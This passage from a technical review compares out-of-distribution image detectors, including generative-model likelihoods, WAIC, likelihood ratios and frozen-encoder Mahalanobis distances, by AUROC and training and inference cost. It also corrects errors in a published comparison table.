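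Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran a similar test with a smaller encoder, a convolutional ResNet-18 trained to classify the in-distribution dataset. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the diffusion likelihood scored 0.933. The table gives the paper's averages over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets for this likelihood and two simpler scores on the same features. The Gaussian score, unlike the Mahalanobis detector, ignores correlations between features.

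| In-distribution data | OOD data | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbour | Simple Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.754 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.932 | 0.772 |

In both papers, likelihood works far better on features than on pixels for CIFAR-10. On larger datasets, Ding and colleagues report some of their best results, but Järve and colleagues report near-chance detection of near-OOD images. The nearest-neighbour score does well on the same features, so the features do not explain the poor detection. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for 200 classes.

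The encoder's type probably contributes too. Ding and colleagues also got weaker likelihoods from convolutional encoders, and they point to the larger number of features and an activation function that skews their distribution. The number of features cannot explain the ResNet-18 result, because that network has only 512 features, fewer than a ViT-B. Even so, Ding and colleagues' convolutional encoders stayed above 0.8, so the quality of the density model must account for much of the difference.

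The simple Gaussian was more accurate than the ImageNet-200 diffusion model, even though it trained in less than a minute on a laptop processor and the diffusion model took about 19 hours on a V100 card.

### The cost of pretraining

The Mahalanobis detector uses no generative model, but its encoder had to be pretrained. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that pretraining the family's largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took 61,440 H100 GPU hours and 47 megawatt-hours of electricity. Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching models took 20 GPU hours each, so the same number of hours would train about 3,000 of them, and more on H100s, which are faster than the cards they used. The whole DINOv3 project used roughly 9 million GPU hours. The encoders that Barkley and colleagues tested are smaller, and training them to imitate the largest model took additional GPU hours.

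Whether the pretraining compute should count toward the detector's total depends on why the encoder exists. Meta trained DINOv3 for many visual tasks, and a user who downloads it does none of the pretraining. If the user's system already runs the encoder to classify images, the detector doesn't need an extra forward pass. Someone who needs only a detector for small images has to run a large network on every input, but one pass still compares well with the 197 evaluations that DUO needs.

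For unusual data, a frozen encoder may work well only if it was pretrained on similar images. Ding and colleagues treated microscope images of healthy tissue as in-distribution and tumours as OOD. The likelihood on DINOv1 features scored 0.613, while the likelihood on features from Uni, an encoder pretrained on tissue images, scored 0.894. Where no such encoder exists, one would have to be pretrained, and training a generative model on the user's own images may take much less compute.

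### Has the encoder already seen the OOD classes?

An OOD input should be unfamiliar to the system, but a large encoder's training data may already include similar images. *DINOv3* describes training data that include all of ImageNet-22k, the full ImageNet collection, and 1,689 million images selected from public Instagram posts. SSB-hard takes its OOD classes from the same ImageNet collection, so the DINOv3 encoder has very probably trained on them.

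It is less clear whether the pretraining data included the small datasets. *DINOv2* (2023) lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among the datasets used to find similar web images for pretraining, but its table of the final training data includes neither. SVHN is in neither the list nor the table. The developers removed near-copies of their evaluation images, but other pictures of the same things could remain.

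Exposure could help by giving the OOD classes a distinct place among the features. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, compared the 9 NINCO classes that also occur in ImageNet-21k (the full ImageNet collection) with the 55 that do not. Most detectors did better on the overlapping classes, but the groups differ in size and difficulty, so overlap may not be the reason. On the classes outside ImageNet-21k, a ViT with a class-based Mahalanobis distance was still the best detector. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, one such ViT wrongly accepted 31.7% of the OOD images, compared with 56.5% for class confidence. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) also found that ImageNet-21k pretraining gave the strongest detectors, but a larger training set improves features in general, so this finding can't isolate the effect of exposure.

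Pretraining on the OOD classes can also hurt detection. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K, using new images of ImageNet classes as the OOD data. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's frozen features for CIFAR-10 and scored images by the classifier's confidence. An encoder pretrained with labels reached 0.958, but MoCo v2, pretrained without labels, reached only 0.694. Their explanation is that pretraining with labels groups each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, while pretraining without labels scatters its images, so some fall where the CIFAR-10 classifier is confident.

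Detectors based on distances between features avoided the problem. The nearest-neighbour score reached 1.000 with both encoders, as did a class-based Mahalanobis distance. These results overstate the detectors' accuracy because the CIFAR images were blurry enlargements and the ImageNet images were sharp. With Food-101 as the in-distribution data, both sources were ordinary photographs, and the nearest-neighbour score still raised MoCo v2's result from 0.687 to 0.998. A distance-based detector can therefore detect OOD classes that its encoder has already seen, but the experiment does not show how well it would handle classes the encoder had never seen.

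The direct test is to pretrain again without the relevant classes. *OpenPatch* (2023) did this for three-dimensional objects, removing every class identical or related to those in the test. Accuracy fell slightly, and the paper attributes most of the drop to the smaller pretraining set. Because the experiment removed in-distribution classes as well as OOD ones, it does not isolate the effect of having seen the OOD classes. None of these studies repeats it with an image encoder of DINOv3's scale, which would take tens of thousands of GPU hours per run. House numbers in the Instagram photographs may therefore have contributed to the 0.990 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The ViT-B trained with ImageNet labels scored 0.942 without those photographs, which limits how much they can explain.

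A leak into the detector's own fitting data has the opposite effect. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to the presence of memos, the benchmark's "OOD" class, in the data used to fit the detector. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the encoder, the score rose to 0.911. Label-free detectors are prone to this mistake because nobody has to look at the images used to fit them. The warning sign is a class that a classifier trained with labels separates almost perfectly while every unsupervised detector scores below 0.65. In an audit of 24 standard dataset pairs, only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 showed this pattern, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair rather than a leak.

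## Accuracy and cost side by side

A Mahalanobis detector on frozen features trains no generative model, while WAIC trains five. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues published a table listing the AUROC and the number of generative models trained for 15 detectors. Most of its figures come from other papers, so they need checking before they are used to judge whether accuracy rises with the number of models.

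### The 2022 table

The first four columns below repeat the published figures. The last column compares them with the original papers and with re-tests.

| Detector | Generative models | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC, VAE and Glow | 5 | 0.766 | 1.000 | most re-tests fail on SVHN |
| Likelihood regret, VAE | 1 | 0.988 | 0.875 | agrees |
| Hierarchical VAE | 1 | 0.984 | 0.891 | figures from two different models |
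| MSMA | 1 | 0.693 | 0.991 | 0.826 on MNIST with another density model |
| Outlier Exposure, PixelCNN++ | 1 | – | 0.758 | version without labels |
| Ratio to mutated-image model, PixelCNN++ | 2 | 0.997 | 0.912 | original tables have 0.994 and 0.930 |
| Glow with PNG | 1 | – | 0.754 | agrees |
| PixelCNN++ with PNG | 1 | – | 0.823 | agrees |
| Glow with FLIF | 1 | 0.998 | 0.950 | original has 0.997 on MNIST |
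| PixelCNN++ with FLIF | 1 | 0.967 | 0.929 | agrees |
| Ratio to local model, PixelCNN | 2 | 1.000 | 0.969 | agrees |
| Ratio to general model, Glow | 2 | – | 0.939 | agrees |
| Ratio to general model, PixelCNN++ | 2 | – | 0.944 | agrees |
| Classifier against crops | 0 | 0.731 | 0.972 | 0.980 elsewhere in the same paper |
| Classifier against general images | 0 | 0.973 | 0.982 | agrees |

Even if the reported figures are taken at face value, AUROC does not rise steadily with the number of generative models. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the average AUROC is 0.977 for the two classifiers, 0.871 for the eight one-model detectors and 0.941 for the four two-model ratios. WAIC, the only detector with five models, has a perfect score on SVHN but the third-lowest of ten scores on FashionMNIST against MNIST. The one-model detectors alone range from 0.754 to 0.991 on SVHN, a wider spread than the gap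 between any two of the three averages.

Zhang and colleagues copied WAIC's 1.000 correctly from the original result, but they do not mention the failed replications. Ren and colleagues, whose ratio has its own row in the table, had already measured 0.146 for WAIC in 2019. With that figure, WAIC, the five-model detector, would drop from first place on SVHN to last.

One later re-test does support WAIC. Li, Wang and colleagues, who proposed the Resultant detector, measured 0.943 on SVHN with five VAEs. Wang and colleagues also used VAEs but got 0.14. WAIC's accuracy on this pair therefore depends too heavily on the models for a single figure to represent it.

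The figures in the likelihood-ratio row, 0.997 and 0.912, do not appear in Ren and colleagues' tables, and their text gives yet another value for MNIST, 0.996. The figures in the 2022 table probably come from Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, who had printed the same ones a year earlier. The discrepancy on SVHN is smaller than the standard error of the original result, so it hardly matters. Replication is a larger problem. Mahmood and colleagues ran Ren and colleagues' code and could not reproduce the published results. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who also used the original code, got only 0.126 on SVHN. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) came close to the published results with its own PixelCNN++, and suggests that its simpler architecture explains the slightly lower scores.

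The table also understates MSMA's accuracy. The 0.693 on MNIST comes from a version that compares an image's score lengths with those of its nearest training images. A mixture of Gaussians fitted to the same lengths from the same network reached 0.826. Part of the gap between 0.693 and 0.997 reflects tuning, because Mahmood and colleagues used default settings and left tuning to future work, whereas Ren and colleagues tuned their ratio on other OOD data.

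The hierarchical VAE's 0.891 on SVHN comes from the larger model, BIVA, and its 0.984 on MNIST comes from a smaller one. The Outlier Exposure figure is for the version without labels, which is the right one for this comparison.

Four of the 15 detectors (Outlier Exposure, the two ratios to a general model and the classifier against general images) also use auxiliary images, but the table does not mark them. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh grouped such methods under a separate heading in 2021. The 2022 paper compares them in another table, but its table of model counts mixes them with the other detectors.

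The caption of the 2022 table has two mistakes. It includes a note that the typicality results are for batches of two images, but the table has no typicality row. The 2021 table has the same stray note. The 2022 caption also describes every result as an average over five runs, but Ren and colleagues averaged over ten.

The 2021 table contains a more serious error, in a column that the 2022 version leaves out. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it lists FLIF scores of 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++, which are the original paper's results for CIFAR-100. The original results for CelebA were 0.863 and 0.776, so the local ratio, at 0.949, led by much less than the table shows.

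### The same models under different scores

Even with every figure corrected, the rows would still differ in architecture, training and tuning as well as in number of models. A fairer comparison applies several scores to the same trained models. In the re-test by Morningstar and colleagues, the three one-model methods had average ranks of 1.2 (DoSE), 2.2 (likelihood) and 2.7 (typicality), where lower is better. The average rank was 3.06 for WAIC, which uses five models, and 4.19 for the two-model ratio.

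Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and added a one-model score of their own, the white-noise test. An autoregressive model predicts each colour value from the earlier ones. The test subtracts the prediction and divides by the typical size of the error. For familiar images, the remaining values should be uncorrelated, like white noise. An unfamiliar image contains structure that the model did not predict, so neighbouring errors tend to be alike. The test adds up the squared correlations,

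Q = d · Σₗ ρₗ²,

where d is the number of colour values and ρₗ is the correlation between errors that are l places apart. For 32×32 colour images, Wang and colleagues use only multiples of 96 for l, which compare each value with those directly below it in the same colour channel. Without any real correlation, each term averages about 1. A correlation of 0.1 gives 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31, so even a weak pattern stands out.

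They trained their models on CIFAR-10 and tested them on about ten OOD sources. In the table, the mutation ratio is Ren and colleagues' method, and the average ranks cover all the sources.

| Score | Generative models | SVHN, VAE | Average rank, VAE | SVHN, PixelCNN++ | Average rank, PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Two-sided likelihood | 1 | 0.85 | 4.1 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
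| Compressor | 1 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| White noise | 1 | 0.88 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| Mutation ratio | 2 | 0.96 | 4.3 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| WAIC | several | 0.14 | 3.7 | – | – |

With the VAE, the two-model ratio had the best result on SVHN but the worst average rank, scoring 0.22 on CelebA, 0.08 on ImageNet and 0.00 on random noise. Someone who tested only SVHN would conclude that the second model was worth training. With PixelCNN++, the ratio was best on ImageNet but scored 0.04 on squares of a single colour. No score was best on every source, but the compressor and white-noise scores had the best average ranks with either model, and each uses only one generative model.

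The ratio also became less reliable with a larger network. When Wang and colleagues used the standard PixelCNN++ settings, the ratio flagged unseen CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD with an AUROC above 0.9. They switched to a smaller model and trained it for only 20 passes through the data.

These comparisons show that the choice of score matters far more than the number of models. A second model may still help, since both re-tests covered only ratios whose base model was trained on mutated images. Ratios to a local or general model did better in their original papers, but neither re-test includes them.

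### Training for ten datasets

The methods' training requirements differ most when a user has several in-distribution datasets. The table shows what each method needs for ten such datasets, assuming all the images have the same format.

| Method | Generative models to train | Images from outside the ten datasets | Work per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC, five models | 50 | none | 5 likelihoods |
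| Ratio to mutated-image model | 20 | none for training | 2 likelihoods |
| Ratio to local model | 20, ten of them small | none | 2 likelihoods |
| Ratio to shared general model | 11 | 1 million | 2 likelihoods |
| Likelihood, typicality or DoSE | 10 | none | 1 likelihood |
| Compressor score | 10 | none | 1 likelihood and 1 compression |
| Likelihood regret | 10 | none | 100 or 300 refitting steps |
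| DUO | 10 | none | 197 evaluations |
| Classifier against general images | 0, but 10 classifiers | 300,000 | 1 pass |
| DiffPath | 1, or 0 if downloaded | pretraining data, if downloaded | 10 evaluations |
| Frozen encoder with Mahalanobis distance | 0 | pretraining data | 1 pass |

If every generative model took 20 hours to train on one graphics card, as Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching models did, WAIC would need 1,000 hours, the ratio to a mutated-image model 400, the ratio to a shared general model 220, and a one-model score 200. Sharing the general model would therefore cut the extra training for a ratio from 200 hours to 20.

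Tuning can require training more models than the final detector uses. To choose the mutation rate, Wang and colleagues tried three values, each with its own base model. Repeating that search for ten datasets would require training ten in-distribution models and 30 base models, for a total of 40 instead of 20. A developer would also need suitable OOD data to choose among the mutation rates.

Network size can affect training computation more than the number of generative models does. Li, Wang and colleagues trained each of their VAEs for at most 1,000 passes, or 50 million images for CIFAR-10, and the encoder and decoder had only three convolutional layers each. Zhang and colleagues' classifier also trained for 1,000 passes, but it had 28 much wider layers and trained on base images as well as CIFAR-10. Their detector, which uses no generative model, therefore almost certainly took more computation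 to train than one of these VAEs, and possibly more than five.

In a system that processes many images, scoring can take as long as training. With Bomatter and colleagues' models, the four extra members of a WAIC ensemble take 80 hours to train and add 24 minutes of scoring for every 1,000 test images. The extra scoring also reaches 80 hours after 200,000 images.

The gap widens if the system doesn't know which of the ten datasets an image should belong to and has to check them all. WAIC would then need 50 likelihoods per image and the mutation ratio 20. Using one shared general model for all ten ratios reduces the 20 to 11, because that model's likelihood only has to be computed once. A frozen encoder still needs only one pass, followed by ten distance calculations that take little compute.

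### Computation for each test image

Using more computation on each image does not reliably improve detection either. Barkley and colleagues list AUROCs beside the number of function evaluations for six pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-10 or CelebA as the in-distribution data. Two of the detectors use diffusion models to rebuild the test image. LMD removes parts of the image and fills them in, while DDPM-OOD adds noise and then removes it.

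| Detector | Evaluations per image | Average AUROC, six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 0.854 |
| Likelihood of a diffusion model | 1,000 | 0.482 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 0.632 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.901 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.899 |
| SCOPED | 4 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv3 ViT-L | 1 | 0.991 |

On CIFAR-10, LMD scored 0.992 against SVHN but only 0.557 against CelebA, so its average is about the same as SCOPED's even though it uses 2,500 times as many evaluations. Like the model count, the number of evaluations ignores the size of the network, and one pass through a large transformer can take more computation than one pass through a small diffusion model. This difference could shrink the encoder's advantage over MSMA, but would hardly shrink its advantage over a detector that uses 10,000 evaluations.

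### Whether the two main pairs are enough

Most of these comparisons use FashionMNIST against MNIST and CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and both pairs leave little room for improvement. In the 2022 table, seven of the ten scores on MNIST are above 0.96, and nine of the fifteen on SVHN are above 0.92. Many of the differences between neighbouring rows are smaller than the two-model ratio's standard error on SVHN, which was about 0.04 over ten runs.

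The SVHN pair also doesn't require a deep model. Wang and colleagues applied their white-noise test to a linear model, which is equivalent to fitting one multivariate Gaussian to the pixels. The test scored 0.95 with this model, compared with 0.83 with PixelCNN++ and 0.67 and 0.88 with two VAEs. The Gaussian's likelihood scored 0.02, so even this simple model shows the failure that drew attention to deep generative models in 2018. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard pairs differ mostly in low-level detail.

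To test for differences in content, they used the classes of CIFAR-100 that contain neither vehicles nor animals other than insects. The linear test dropped to 0.60, and the version with PixelCNN++ scored 0.58. Applying the linear test to what a VAE failed to reconstruct gave 0.84 with the smaller VAE and 0.80 with the larger one. A deep generative model therefore seems unnecessary on SVHN, but a VAE raises the score substantially on this harder pair.

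They also generated two sets of images, one showing two ImageNet classes and the other showing blends of the two. On these images, plain likelihood did much better than on the standard pairs, and the white-noise test no longer led consistently. In one of the three versions, the OOD images were slightly more complex than the in-distribution ones, and the compressor score with an autoregressive model did no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest designing detectors for particular problems, using what the developer knows about likely OOD inputs. They add that low-level differences can be worth detecting, such as those between radiographs from different hospitals. SVHN is a reasonable test of whether a detector picks up low-level differences, but a poor test of whether it has learned what the images show.

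The full CIFAR-100 dataset gives a different picture of cost from SVHN. The table collects results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

| Detector | Generative models | Outside images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC, Glow | 5 | none | 0.532 |
| Ratio to general model, Glow | 2 | 1 million | 0.668 |
| The same ratio, trained to reject general images | 2 | 1 million | 0.845 |
| DoSE (SVM), Glow | 1 | none | 0.571 |
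| EigenScore | 1 | 500 OOD images for tuning | 0.884 |
| Classifier against general images | 0 | 300,000 | 0.859 |
| Mahalanobis distance, DINOv3 ViT-L | 0 | pretraining data | 0.970 |

All the detectors above 0.8 used outside images for training, tuning or pretraining. The type of outside data matters too, since a binary classifier scored only 0.586 when its outside images came from OpenImages instead of 80 Million Tiny Images. For near-OOD detection, suitable outside data seems to help much more than extra generative models. EigenScore is a partial exception, because it used OOD images only to choose its noise levels.

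Tuning on OOD data also makes the main pairs harder to interpret. The published results for the mutated-image ratio and the hierarchical VAE use settings chosen with OOD data, and the compressor score depends on the file format, which a developer could not choose reliably without such data.

### When the datasets change places

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether a correction does harm where the likelihood already works, which neither main pair shows. They used five pairs that are hard for likelihood and the same pairs with the datasets swapped. The hard pairs are the two main pairs plus CIFAR-100 against SVHN, CelebA against CIFAR-10, and CelebA against CIFAR-100. Most of the scores use the same kind of VAE, but the hierarchical ratios use VAEs with several layers of codes. The averages below are calculated from their published results.

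| Score | Generative models | Average, hard pairs | Average, swapped pairs | SVHN against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1 | 0.234 | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| Hierarchical ratio | 1 | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.642 |
| Hierarchical ratio, adaptive version | 1 | 0.779 | 0.599 | 0.347 |
| Likelihood regret | 1 | 0.711 | 0.804 | 0.948 |
| PNG | 1 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.993 |
| Mutation ratio | 2 | 0.572 | 0.862 | 0.979 |
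| WAIC | 5 | 0.676 | 0.790 | 0.969 |
| Resultant | 1, plus a fitted prior | 0.866 | 0.891 | 0.999 |

All six older corrections do worse than plain likelihood on SVHN against CIFAR-10, and five of them also do worse on average over the swapped pairs. The clearest example is the adaptive hierarchical ratio, which did well on both main pairs (0.942 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.980 on FashionMNIST against MNIST) but fell below chance when SVHN became the in-distribution dataset. WAIC has such losses even though it uses five models. With one model, PNG has a much higher average on the hard pairs and about the same average on the swapped ones.

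The exact ranking is less certain. The PNG score reached 0.993 on SVHN against CIFAR-10 here, but Xiao and colleagues measured 0.524 with a different VAE. The hierarchical ratio scored 0.642, well below the 0.939 in its original paper. Li, Wang and colleagues designed Resultant with these swapped pairs in mind, so its lead needs an independent test.

Resultant avoids the usual loss by changing how it corrects for complexity. It finds the number n of singular values, or components of the pixel matrix, that it needs to reconstruct an image to a fixed accuracy. With n₀ as the reference number for in-distribution images, the complexity term is

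C(x) = n/n₀ if n < n₀, and (2n₀ − n)/n₀ otherwise.

If n₀ is 20, C is 1 for an image that needs 20 components and 0.5 for images that need 10 or 30. Resultant adds a multiple of C to the log-likelihood, so a low C makes an image look more out-of-distribution. An ordinary compressor correction would instead make the most complex image look the most in-distribution. But C has the same weakness as a typicality test, because OOD images of ordinary complexity get the highest values, possibly higher than those of a varied in-distribution dataset.

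The other part of Resultant, the prior fitted to the codes of training images, corrects a different fault. Used alone, the prior scored 0.897 on FashionMNIST against MNIST but 0.396 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while the complexity term alone scored 0.341 and 0.878 on the same pairs. Together they scored 0.992 and 0.945. Each main pair therefore tests mostly one of the two corrections, so success on one pair is weak evidence of success on the other.

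Success on both is weak evidence of success on other OOD sources. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, Resultant scored 0.677 on face photographs, 0.630 on scenes and 0.530 on traffic signs. It beat the VAE's likelihood on all three, but the drop from 0.945 on house numbers to 0.530 on traffic signs is larger than the gap between the best and worst SVHN results in the 2022 table.
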